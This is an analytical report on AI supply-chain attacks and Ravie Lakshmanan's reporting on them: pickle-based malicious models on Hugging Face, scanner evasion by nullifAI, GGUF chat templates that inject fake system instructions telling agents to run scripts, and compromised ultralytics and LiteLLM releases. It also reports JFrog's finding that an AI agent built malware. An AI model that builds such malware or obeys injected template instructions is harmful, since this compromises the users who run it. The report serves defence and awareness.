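# Ravie Lakshmanan on AI supply-chain risks: malicious models and hallucinated packages

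## Who Ravie Lakshmanan is and what his reporting covers

Ravie Lakshmanan is a journalist who covers cybersecurity and privacy for The Hacker News, an online news outlet for security professionals. (It is unrelated to Hacker News, the discussion forum that the start-up investor Y Combinator runs.) On his website, Lakshmanan lists a master's degree in journalism and computer science from Columbia University, programming jobs at Infosys and Goldman Sachs, reporting for Financial Planning and The Next Web, and a job as an analyst researching disinformation at Logically. On the site's *About* page, the publishers of The Hacker News call it independent and claim 50 million readers a year.

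Since 2024, Lakshmanan has reported several times on attacks in which criminals reach software developers through the AI components they download. The component may be a trained model, a library that connects a program to a model, or a package whose name a coding assistant has made up. He was writing about weak supply chains before the AI boom. The Next Web's *All Articles By Ravie Lakshmanan* includes a piece from around 2019, with a headline on that subject, about attacks against the security firms Avast and NordVPN.

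### What a developer downloads

Developers write very little of a modern program themselves. To add a chatbot to a shop's website, for example, a developer will install a library that connects to the model, and that library depends on others, which have dependencies of their own. Developers also use outside tools to test the code and prepare it for release. The software supply chain is all the outside code, tools and files that go into a program, and the services that deliver them. Developers seldom read this code, so an attacker who can change one popular component gets into many programs without having to break into each one. In December 2024, a cryptocurrency miner was found in two versions of ultralytics, a Python AI library. The makers of ComfyUI, a program that depends on ultralytics, then had to warn their own users, according to The Hacker News' *Ultralytics AI Library* (2024).

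Developers get much of this code from package registries, which are public services that let them install shared code by name. PyPI serves Python and npm serves JavaScript. When a developer types a command such as `pip install ultralytics`, the registry sends back whatever files were uploaded under that name. Anyone can open an account and claim a name that isn't taken. The files don't have to match the source code that a project displays on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code and review changes to it. Even a careful developer who reads and approves the code on GitHub may therefore install something different.

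A model hub distributes trained models the way a registry distributes code, and Hugging Face is the largest hub. A trained model consists mostly of weights, the numbers adjusted during training. A download from the hub is usually a file of weights with some description of how to arrange them. Whether that file is plain data, like a photograph, depends on its format.

In Lakshmanan's reporting, a "malicious model" is a file that attacks the computer of whoever opens it. The phrase could also mean a model that will help its user do harm, but a model like that can be safe to load. Hugging Face has plenty of those as well. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counts more than 6,500 on the site in July with tags indicating that someone had removed their safety filters.

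### A saved object that runs code

Pickle is Python's format for saving objects to a file. An object in Python can be nearly anything, from a list of numbers to a half-finished game of chess, and no simple fixed layout would suit them all. A pickle file therefore holds a series of small instructions for rebuilding the object, and to load the file is to carry them out. One of the available instructions is to call a function. A few harmless lines are enough to show the consequence:

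```python
import pickle

class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("Hello from inside the file",))

saved = pickle.dumps(Greeting())
pickle.loads(saved)      # prints: Hello from inside the file
```

When Python saves an object with `pickle`, it calls the object's `__reduce__` method to get instructions for rebuilding the object later. Here, the instructions are to call `print` with a particular sentence. `pickle.dumps` writes them into the saved data, and `pickle.loads` carries them out, so the sentence appears on the screen even though the loading program has no code to print it. The program doesn't need the definition of `Greeting` either, since the saved data contains just the name of a function and the text to pass to it.

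If an attacker replaces `print` with a function that sends commands to the operating system, loading the file runs those commands with the permissions of the person who loaded it. *From .pth to p0wned*, a blog post by the security company Rapid7, describes model files on Hugging Face that used this method to fetch remote access trojans, programs that let an outsider control the machine. Rapid7 accurately calls the ability to run code "a feature". Pickle was designed to allow this, so a patch can't simply remove the problem.

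The order of the instructions matters too. In CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*, Karlo Zanki, a researcher at the security company ReversingLabs, explains that loading "works like an interpreter", with Python carrying out each instruction as it comes without first checking that the rest of the file is valid. A file can therefore do its damage even if a later part of it is broken. This is part of nullifAI, a technique for getting malicious models past security scanners, which ReversingLabs found in two models on Hugging Face in early 2025.

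This matters beyond Python specialists because PyTorch, one of the main libraries for building AI models, relies on pickle to save them. In *Malicious ML Models on Hugging Face Leverage Broken Pickle Format*, Lakshmanan (2025) describes a PyTorch file as "nothing but a compressed pickle file". That is accurate enough for a news item, although the archive normally keeps the weights in separate files beside the pickle.

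Safetensors is the main alternative. A file in this format stores only numbers and descriptive data. It opens with a short table that gives the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the blocks follow. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so loading the file runs no code from it. Someone could still write "Hello from inside the file" into the table as a label, but loading the file would not print it. Safetensors cannot save arbitrary Python objects, though that hardly matters for weights. A Python script in the same download can still do harm if somebody runs it.

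### Attacks on names

A registry delivers packages by name, so owning the name that a developer or their software is about to request can be enough for an attack. The attacker may not have to tamper with any existing package.

Typosquatting is registering a misspelling of a real package's name to catch people who mistype it. Dependency confusion is publishing a package on a public registry under the same name as a company's private one, so that the company's tools fetch the public package by mistake. Slopsquatting is registering a package name that AI models invent, so that people or agents who trust the models install the attacker's code.

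張 (2026), in *幽靈依賴* ("phantom dependencies"), a Taiwanese news article, compares the three attacks by what the attacker relies on: a typing mistake, a package manager that looks in the public registry first, or a model that keeps making up the same name. Careful typing doesn't prevent the third attack, because the developer copies the name exactly as the model gave it. 張 also points out that when a coding agent chooses and installs packages by itself, the attacker doesn't need to fool a person. The term for this third attack, "slopsquatting", comes from Seth Larson, a developer in residence at the Python Software Foundation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Hallucinations Create "Slopsquatting" Supply Chain Threat*, which relies on the security company Socket for the attribution.

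### How the articles are made

Lakshmanan's report of 21 October 2026 on LiteLLM, a popular Python package that connects programs to language models, is a good example of his reporting. The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) opens with a sentence that gives the news and links to technical write-ups by four security companies: SafeDep, Socket, StepSecurity and Upwind. It then gives a statement from LiteLLM's director of security, Oliver Jensen, a list of the infected files, a quotation from StepSecurity on what the malware does, and links to the site's earlier stories about a March attack on the same package. Lakshmanan then passes on the advice to replace any exposed credentials, working from a clean machine, and to stay on an earlier version.

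Not every article has all these parts. The nullifAI article is based on a single report, which ReversingLabs shared with The Hacker News, and contains no advice for users.

The great merit of the form is speed. The attackers published their version of LiteLLM at about 11:40 UTC. Socket had an analysis online two hours later, and Lakshmanan's article carries the same day's date. For somebody who had installed the package that morning this was worth a good deal, because a stolen key stays useful to the thief until its owner replaces it. What the article could not yet explain was how the attackers had got in; Jensen didn't know either. Lakshmanan went back to the question three days later, in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), this time working from LiteLLM's own account of its mistakes. (One line of the timeline in that article has the wrong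 year.)

Lakshmanan's links to earlier incidents show readers repeated methods that they would miss if they read about each attack separately. In October, for example, he noted that the malware started itself by the same method as in March, through a file that Python processes whenever it starts up.

The weakness of his reporting is that most of the researchers he quotes work for companies that sell protection against the threats they describe. A banner at the top of Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) has the words "Dealing with a supply chain attack?" and the sales team's telephone number. ReversingLabs (2025) announced nullifAI in a press release that appears under an offer of a free trial, and Lakshmanan's article followed two days later. Security companies also publicize his articles. ReversingLabs has put the opening of his ultralytics article on its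 own site, under the same offer, and Silent Push lists articles of his in its news section.

The Hacker News sells security companies what it calls an "Organic Article", which looks like editorial content and runs in the main news feed beside the regular stories, according to its *Advertising Deliverables Guidelines*. Its *Contact us* page invites press releases and lists Lakshmanan's address as one of three for tips. The site therefore has a commercial interest in the companies that supply it with news. None of this is evidence that anyone pays for Lakshmanan's own reports.

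This probably shouldn't worry a reader much where the basic facts of an incident are concerned. Four companies, at least some of them competitors, examined the same LiteLLM release in October and the victim confirmed the attack, so there is little doubt that the release was malicious. The two earlier articles, on ultralytics and nullifAI, have narrower support. Zanki is the only researcher Lakshmanan quotes in either, and neither describes any attempt to reproduce ReversingLabs' findings.

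Claims about scale deserve the most suspicion. For example, another outlet, SC Media, took the headline figure in *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) from the trade publication Security Week, which had it from the security company CloudSEK. CloudSEK had cautioned that its numbers were a reconstruction of who might have been exposed and needed independent verification. SC Media included that caution in its last paragraph but not in the headline. Lakshmanan handled a similar point better in the nullifAI article, where he told readers that the models were probably a proof of concept and not a live attack, a detail that makes the discovery less alarming and so doesn't benefit its discoverer. However, he wrote only "It's believed", without indicating by whom.

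Interviews with Lakshmanan are hard to find. His website mentions a newsletter called Zero-day and an essay on algorithmic accountability in recruiting, and it lists fairness in intelligent systems among his interests. He does not argue a case in these news reports, so a reader can judge his view of AI supply-chain attacks only from what he selects and how he frames it. He begins the ultralytics article with "In yet another software supply chain attack" and calls the compromise of the build process, after human review of the code was over, the most notable aspect. In the nullifAI article he reminds readers that pickle has a long record as a security risk. These choices suggest that he sees the attacks as a series, with the same misplaced trust behind each one, but the evidence is thin, since "yet another" is a stock phrase in news writing.

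### The articles

Four of the relevant articles carry Lakshmanan's byline. The evidence for his byline on the ultralytics report is a reposted copy, *Cryptocurrency Miner Found in PyPI Versions* (2024), which has his name and the date at the top. The Hacker News has also used the collective byline "Newsroom", including in early 2024, so this report credits the site for any article without a confirmed author.

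| Strand | Date | Subject | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious models | 8 February 2025 | nullifAI: evading detection with broken pickle files, in two models on Hugging Face | Lakshmanan |
| Compromised AI libraries | 7 December 2024 | Cryptocurrency miner in ultralytics | Lakshmanan |
| Compromised AI libraries | March 2026 | Malicious versions of LiteLLM | The Hacker News |
| Compromised AI libraries | August 2026 | Follow-up on the March attack | The Hacker News |
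| Compromised AI libraries | 21 October 2026 | Another malicious version of LiteLLM | Lakshmanan, for The Hacker News |
| Compromised AI libraries | 24 October 2026 | How the October attackers got in | Lakshmanan, for The Hacker News |
| Invented package names | 2025 | PhantomRaven, a campaign of malicious npm packages | The Hacker News |

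## Malicious models on Hugging Face, 2024 to 2026

The software security company JFrog searched Hugging Face for harmful files before ReversingLabs did. Its 2024 report, *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, identified around 100 models with "real, harmful payloads". A payload is the part of a malicious file that carries out the attack. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, about 95% of these were PyTorch models and about 20% opened a reverse shell, which connects the victim's machine to the attacker's and runs whatever commands the attacker sends.

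It's harder to tell how many of the 100 were attacks. JFrog also wrote that most "malicious" payloads on the site came from researchers and bug hunters trying to show they could make code run. One of these payloads opened the calculator on a Mac. This is hard to reconcile with a count limited to harmful payloads, unless "harmful" means able to do damage, whatever the author intended.

The model that worried JFrog most, from a user called baller423, opened a reverse shell to an address on a South Korean research network, which suggested that researchers had made it. A similar model connected to a commercial data centre, and its description included a warning not to download it. JFrog connected to the attacker's server from a honeypot, an isolated computer with fake secrets on it, but received no commands before the connection ended a day later. This is consistent with either a researcher's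 test or an attacker who had noticed the trap. Hugging Face blocked another model by the same uploader after users complained. Otherwise, it marked suspicious pickle files as unsafe but left them available.

Safetensors was already available as a safer alternative to pickle, but old files had to be converted, and a program has to load a pickle file to convert it. Hugging Face ran a conversion service. Anyone could name a public repository, and a bot would load its PyTorch file, save the weights as Safetensors and propose the new file to the repository's owner. *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, published in February 2024 by HiddenLayer, another security company, showed that a malicious file could run its code inside the service during conversion.

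The bot's access token was in the same container as the converter, and the container could reach the internet. An attacker could have taken the token and proposed changes to any repository on the site as an official Hugging Face bot. They could also have altered the converter to tamper with every model it converted afterward. HiddenLayer demonstrated the weakness without taking the token and tested the lasting takeover on its own copy. The weakness is not known to have been used in an attack. The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, and Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. Hugging Face had some warning, because Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), an audit of the Safetensors library, had listed code execution in the PyTorch conversion tool among its findings.

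### nullifAI

The pickle data in the two models that ReversingLabs found in early 2025 began with malicious instructions that opened a reverse shell suited to the victim's operating system. None of Hugging Face's scanners had raised an alarm. A screenshot described in heise online's *Hugging Face* shows that two scanners on the site found no problem and that a third, Picklescan, apparently did not recognize the file as a pickle. According to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub*, screenshots of the deleted pages suggest that the models had been on the site for more than eight months.

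PyTorch normally compresses its files as ZIP archives, but whoever made these files used 7z. ReversingLabs thought this was probably one reason Picklescan had missed them. The format also made the attack much less practical, because PyTorch's standard loading function can't open a 7z archive, so a victim would have had to unpack the file some other way first.

Picklescan's other weakness was that it checked whether a pickle file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, whereas Python carries out each instruction as it reads it. ReversingLabs tested this with a harmless file that wrote a line of text to the disk. Picklescan warned about the intact file. When the researchers damaged the file near its end, Picklescan stopped with an error and didn't report the dangerous function. But when they loaded the damaged file, Python wrote the text before it reached the damage.

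ReversingLabs reported the models to Hugging Face on 20 January 2025. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed Picklescan so it could find threats in broken files.

ReversingLabs judged that the models looked more like a proof of concept than an active attack. Neither imitated a popular model or had a name that someone might type by mistake, and the 7z packaging also suggests a test. Help Net Security adds that the name of one, "ballr7", resembles names JFrog found a year earlier, so the same people may have made them. The main evidence for a real attack is that the reverse shell worked and connected to a real address. JFrog had argued in 2024 that researchers should not publish models that do this. A proof of concept is still the more likely explanation, but anyone who managed to load one of the files would have given a stranger control of their computer.

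Lakshmanan's article of 8 February 2025 is accurate on the main facts and stays close to its source. It names both repositories, quotes Zanki at length on why the code runs, and reports that Picklescan has been fixed. Lakshmanan is less careful about the packaging, presenting the 7z format as the reason Picklescan missed the models when ReversingLabs called it the "likely" reason. He also leaves out that PyTorch's standard function could not load the models, the detail readers would most need to judge the danger.

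Lakshmanan mentions a "discrepancy" between Picklescan and Python without explaining that Picklescan checked validity first. He doesn't give the disclosure date or mention that Hugging Face had taken the models down. CyberScoop's article on the same findings included all of this except the point about the standard function. It also quoted Zanki's criticism of Picklescan's basic design, which Lakshmanan's article omits and which stayed relevant longer than the bug.

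Later coverage has made the case less clear. The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (8 May 2026) dates ReversingLabs' discovery to 2024. It then describes nullifAI in the present tense, with no date, straight after JFrog's 100 models, as if it were the technique behind them, although JFrog's count is about a year older than the name. A reader could easily conclude that nullifAI was news in May 2026.

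### What each defence stops

Zanki criticized Picklescan for relying on a blocklist, a list of functions known to be dangerous. Python and its libraries contain a vast number of functions, many of which can be made to run code indirectly. The blocklist would have to include all of these, because an attacker needs only one that is missing. ReversingLabs noted that researchers at the security company Checkmarx had already found some that were missing, and in 2024 JFrog had uploaded a test model to Hugging Face that got past the scan. In December 2025, ten months after the nullifAI article, JFrog disclosed three more flaws in Picklescan.

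Other scanners have missed pickle attacks as well. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, an undated blog post, describes a fake copy of Qwen2, a language model from China, that stayed up for three days and was downloaded 108 times. Every scanner on the site had either reported no issue or not yet finished. A clean scan is weak evidence that a pickle file is safe, but a warning is a good reason not to load the file.

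Safetensors does not depend on recognizing bad code, but it protects only the weights file. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* describes a fake of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The attackers copied the real model's description almost word for word and added a script that fetched a credential stealer when run, regardless of the format of the weights.

Isolation means loading the model in a container or virtual machine. It limits the damage from an attack but doesn't prevent the attack, and it works only if the isolated environment contains nothing worth stealing or has no way to send data out. Hugging Face's conversion service was isolated from the company's other systems, but it held a powerful token and had an open connection to the internet.

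Checking who published the fake Privacy Filter would have exposed it, since the account was not OpenAI's. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* ("trojans in GGUF models on Hugging Face"), advises readers to follow the link from the developer's own website and check who owns the account, because anyone can put a famous name in a model's title. He also suggests recording the exact version of a file that a team has checked, along with its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. A matching hash proves that the file has not changed since the check, but not that it was harmless to begin with. Checking the publisher also helps little when an attacker has stolen the real publisher's credentials.

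### Two attacks that did not need pickle

Avoiding pickle, the obvious lesson of nullifAI, would have stopped most of what JFrog found in 2024 but done little against two cases from November 2026.

In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026), Düzgün, who runs the security research project Malspark, reported five malicious repositories from two accounts. All five contained GGUF files, the usual format for running a language model on one's own computer. A GGUF file holds the model's weights and a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads. The template runs in a restricted environment and can't reach the operating system, but it can add instructions to the conversation without the user seeing them.

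An account called Mir2k attached a Windows trojan to the end of two model files, in a part that programs for running models ignore. The models worked normally. On 26 November, days after uploading them, Mir2k replaced their templates with ones that made the models begin every answer with a command. If the user ran the command, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. The trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and use the computer to mine cryptocurrency.

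The other account, timdedid, targeted people who let an AI agent run commands for them. When the user's message contained a common phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction for the agent to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

Neither attack ran when the files were loaded; a person or an agent had to run a command. That makes them weaker than a pickle that runs code on loading, but it also means a pickle scanner would not detect them. Safetensors would have stopped part of Mir2k's method, because its loader rejects files with extra data at the end, but not timdedid's, because models in that format also come with chat templates, in a separate file.

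Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* had already described poisoned templates in July 2025 and warned that a repository could display a clean template online while the downloaded file contained a different one. Templates are short and readable, and anyone who looks at the right copy can find the added instructions, as the same company argues in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*. People don't look, because they don't think of a template as code. Users of llama.cpp and Ollama, two popular programs for running models, can also replace the built-in template with one they have checked.

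Some of the older advice would have helped. Checking the origin would have shown that Mir2k's account was only days old and had twelve empty repositories named after models not yet released. A team that kept to the first version of the file would have had the trojan on its disk but not the command that started it.

JFrog's case, from 24 November, is closer to nullifAI. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes JFrog's findings about a fake Llama model whose settings file directed the loading program to Python scripts in the same repository. Hugging Face's transformers library runs such scripts only if the user turns on `trust_remote_code`, which people are used to doing because some unusual models need it. With the option on, the scripts ran before the program read any weights and sent passwords and access tokens to another Hugging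 Face repository, where the traffic would look ordinary.

The first version also contained malicious pickles. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has had a good default defense against these, an allowlist of the operations needed to rebuild weights. Unlike Picklescan's blocklist, it stops even dangerous functions that nobody has thought of. But five hours later, the same account published a second model with no weights and therefore no pickles, so this defense didn't apply. Hugging Face displayed no warning on the second model.

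JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built and tested the models. The agent first tested the code on its own machine, and the test published the agent's own keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

Leaving `trust_remote_code` off is the direct defence, but in July 2026 it did not always work. In *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, Mascellino (2026) reported three flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image models, that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it.

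Lakshmanan doesn't seem to have written about either of the November cases. News searches for them return nothing from The Hacker News, though a search can easily miss an article.

### How common malicious models are

Düzgün's headline figure of 3,273,389 public repositories covers every model repository on Hugging Face on 26 November. Five out of that total is about 1.5 per million. But the method was designed to find two tricks in GGUF files, and only 226,310 of those repositories, about 7%, contain GGUF files. Five out of 226,310 is about 22 per million, or one in 45,000.

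Malspark read only the beginnings and ends of those models' files and analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), a Japanese summary that marks the findings as unconfirmed. A manual review then removed security tests and research samples. Three of the five remaining repositories hold identical copies of one model, so the scan found only two attackers.

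It also could not have found some other kinds of attack. JFrog's 13 repositories were already offline. In October, Antipov (2026) reported fake models that mined cryptocurrency for their makers, including one that contained no model, in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (roughly, "They wanted to run Qwen2 and got a crypto farm").

Other counts give very different rates. *Canary*, an undated audit of GGUF models, found 24 malicious templates, which it defines as any that secretly change what the model writes, with or without malware. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a JFrog study that found 400 models with malicious code. The largest number, from the security company Protect AI as reported by The Next Web, includes anything "unsafe or suspicious".

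| Count | What it includes | Models or repositories searched | Found | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Düzgün, all repositories | GGUF attacks judged to be real | 3,273,389 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Düzgün, GGUF only | The same | 226,310 | 5 | 22 |
| *Canary* | Templates that hijack a model's behaviour | about 185,000 | 24 | 130 |
| JFrog, cited by Trend Micro | Models with malicious code | over 1 million | 400 | under 400 |
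| Protect AI, cited by The Next Web | Models with unsafe or suspicious issues | over 4 million | about 51,700 | under 13,000 |

The highest rate in the table is more than 8,000 times the lowest, mostly because the scans counted different things. None of these rates is the chance that a particular download is malicious, which also depends on what a person looks for. For example, all five of Malspark's repositories advertised models without safety filters. Stokel-Walker counted about 6,500 such models in July, which would make the five roughly one in 1,300, though the two counts are months apart and may not use the same labels.

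Düzgün's title turns 2,428 downloads into "2400+ Victims", but he concedes in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads and not people, as Cornelißen points out. A person or an automated system may download the same file several times. Most people who downloaded one of these files would have been at risk only if they used Windows and then ran the command or let an agent run it. Nobody knows how many computers the trojan infected.

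The timing lowers the likely number further. The five repositories had 1,502 downloads when Malspark scanned them on 26 November and 926 more by the next day. Mir2k's two models account for 1,946 of these 2,428 downloads, so at least 1,020 of their downloads came before the scan. Many of those copies probably lack the command that starts the trojan, because Mir2k added it only on the day of the scan. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that the count kept rising after Düzgün published, to 2,807 on 28 November. Some of the late downloads may have been by people who wanted to study the malware.

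The count also doesn't include copies hosted elsewhere. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but Cornelißen found one of timdedid's models still available that day in Ollama's public library, with 173 downloads. He confirmed that its hash matched the one Düzgün had published.

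## Compromised AI libraries, 2024 to 2026

Attackers took control of what the real ultralytics project released in 2024, and the same happened to LiteLLM twice in 2026. The malicious versions had the right package name and arrived like any other update. Checking the publisher would have exposed most of the fakes on Hugging Face, but it doesn't help when someone else controls a genuine publisher's releases.

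Popular projects automate their releases. A service such as GitHub Actions runs a workflow, a script that builds the package from source code and uploads it to a registry. The workflow needs credentials for the upload, and it often downloads outside tools. An attacker who controls the workflow or copies its credentials can publish as the project without changing the code that people review.

### Ultralytics, December 2024

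The ultralytics library runs YOLO models, which find objects in images. Schneier writes in *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* that the library had almost 60 million downloads when it was attacked, and that the attacker used a flaw that was already known.

The attacker got in through the name of a branch, a separate line of work in a code repository. Anyone who proposes a change on GitHub can choose the name of the branch it comes from, and one of the project's workflows copied that name straight into an operating system command. HiddenLayer found that on 4 December a user called openimbot opened two draft proposals from branches with commands in their names, and the workflow ran those commands, much as loading a pickle file can run code stored in it.

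According to the security company Snyk, the commands fetched a script that stole access tokens and tampered with the build cache, a store of downloaded components that a workflow reuses to save time. The next builds used the altered cache and put a cryptocurrency miner into versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, while the code on GitHub stayed clean. *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), a security advisory from OSV, explains that the miner started when a program created a YOLO model. The miner then used the victim's processor to earn money for the attacker.

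A cryptocurrency miner is easy to notice because it uses so much processing power. Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, reports that one user complained of processors running at 100% after the update, and that others saw that the code on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub. A credential stealer that ran for a few seconds might have gone undetected for longer.

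Lakshmanan's article of 7 December reported two affected versions of ultralytics, but there were eventually four. The attacker uploaded the later two, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, directly with a PyPI token the project had never revoked. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) suggests the token may have been left over from before ultralytics switched to short-lived credentials. Investigators could tell the two pairs apart because PyPI had a signed record of the publishing workflow for the first pair but not for the second.

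### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM gives programs a single way to call more than 100 language models. Companies often run it as a gateway, a server that all their AI requests pass through. The gateway holds a key for every AI service it calls, so one successful attack can expose them all. A thief can use the keys to run expensive models at the owner's expense.

The March attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran as part of its builds. On 19 March, attackers changed the version labels of Trivy's GitHub component to point to a malicious release, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. The software developer Willison (2026) thinks this release probably stole LiteLLM's PyPI credentials, which the attackers then used to publish directly to PyPI.

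The attackers published LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on 24 March. PyPI blocked both after about 40 minutes, according to *Security Townhall Updates*, a statement by LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). The malware stole cloud credentials, private keys, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, according to Wiz's *Three's a Crowd*.

A bug in the malware exposed the attack. The malware ran whenever Python started, and it also started Python, so each copy launched another until the computer ran out of memory. A user named McMahon traced the crash to LiteLLM and published the finding.

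BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* attributes the attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM to the hacking group TeamPCP. Part of the evidence is a message the attackers left, "teampcp owns BerriAI" (BerriAI is LiteLLM's name on GitHub), which resembles their taunts during the Trivy attack. Since anyone could imitate a taunt, the stronger evidence is Snyk's finding that both attacks used the same malware and sent the stolen data to the same infrastructure. Australian police have since charged two men alleged to be members of the group, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*.

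The Hacker News and several other outlets covered the March attack again in August. By then, data from the breach was online, as TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reported. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* cites an estimate of 195 terabytes. If that is right, most of the data probably came from systems that the stolen keys opened, because keys take up very little space. The figure of 2,500 organizations matches CloudSEK's unverified estimate. The German security company G DATA (2026) warned that thieves may wait before using stolen credentials, and advised companies to replace every key that had passed through LiteLLM.

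### LiteLLM, October 2026

According to Lakshmanan's article of 21 October for The Hacker News, the next malicious version, 1.107.0, installed a file called `cook.pth` containing one line, `import cook`. As in March, this method made the malware run alongside every Python program on the machine, even those that never used LiteLLM. The malware collected cloud credentials, private keys, browser data and the login files of AI coding tools.

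On a gateway, the stealer also took the AI providers' keys from LiteLLM's database, according to Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*. A second component checked a GitHub repository every hour for a server address. If it found one, it ran the stealer again and then ran whatever code the server sent. The repository was offline by the time Lakshmanan wrote.

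In the same article, Jensen said the attacker had used three engineers' GitHub accounts, apparently with stolen tokens. One account started the release and another approved it. Two days later, in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Jensen and Wang (2026) traced the theft to a mistake in May.

LiteLLM had accidentally published the master key to its Agent Platform, an internal system for coding agents. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the file and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October, the attacker used it to enter the platform. The agents needed a GitHub token to propose code changes, and LiteLLM had given them an unrestricted one that belonged to the owner of its GitHub organization. GitHub treats such a token as having already passed two-factor authentication, so the attacker faced no further check.

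The attacker used the owner's token to run workflows that stole two engineers' tokens, and deleted the records minutes later. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows* (Zanki, 2026), which Socket published on 23 October, the same day as LiteLLM's account, also reports these workflows.

The attacker then tried to make the release process build from a different repository. The proposal failed to get the approvals it needed, so the attacker used the owner's token to turn the restrictions off. The new source was `Berri-AI/litellm`, which differs from the real `BerriAI/litellm` by a hyphen. Lakshmanan's follow-up for The Hacker News and LiteLLM's own account give these times for the day of the release:

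| 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker removes the restrictions and changes the source |
| About 11:40 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Docker images, ready-to-run copies of the software, follow |
| 11:53 | The attacker begins deleting records of the release |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at Upwind, reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM becomes aware of the malicious version |
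| 13:23 | PyPI blocks it |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM has removed or replaced the Docker images |

On the first day, LiteLLM said that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". According to its later account, the owner's token could switch off the other controls, so they seem to have been much less independent than LiteLLM first said. Martin repeated the phrase on 26 October, three days after LiteLLM warned that parts of its early statements were wrong or incomplete.

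Martin also reports Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads. As with the models on Hugging Face, that isn't a count of victims, and no organization had publicly confirmed a breach. But the attacker was using stolen keys about four and a half hours after the release, testing Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

Trend Micro judged that the March campaign did not specifically target AI and that LiteLLM was caught up in it. The October attack looks more deliberately aimed at AI. The malware had code for reading LiteLLM's database, and inside the company's systems the attacker looked mainly for keys to AI models.

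### MemTensor and Tensorlake

Two more of Lakshmanan's articles describe attacks on AI packages within a month of this one. *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (The Hacker News, 23 September 2026) reports the compromise of software that gives AI agents a memory. The attacker pushed code changes that extracted the publishing tokens from MemTensor's release workflows. The malware in the npm package ran when the agent gateway started and each time the agent recalled a memory. During each recall, it also received the text of the user's prompt.

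The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (8 October 2026) describes an attacker adding malicious files to the project's main branch under a maintainer's name. The project's own workflow then published them. Comparing the package with its source code, which exposed the ultralytics attack, would not have revealed this one because the malicious files were in both. The malware was also a worm that looked for other packages the victim could publish and released infected versions of them.

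In these cases, the attackers targeted the automated release process or the credentials it used, a pattern that isn't specific to AI. The worm in Tensorlake belongs to a family that had infected hundreds of npm packages in August, including ordinary caching libraries. AI packages are more valuable targets because of the keys on the machines that run them.

### Which defences would have worked

Pinning means telling the installer to accept only a chosen version. Pinning by digest means accepting only a file with a particular hash. Either would have protected a team that had pinned an earlier LiteLLM release on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that pinned dependencies protected its official Docker image in March. In October, Docker users needed to pin by digest because labels such as `latest` and `main-stable` had moved to the malicious image. The labels on Trivy's component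 had moved in the same way. Pinning does not help a team that pins the bad version during the attack, because the team will keep reinstalling the malware.

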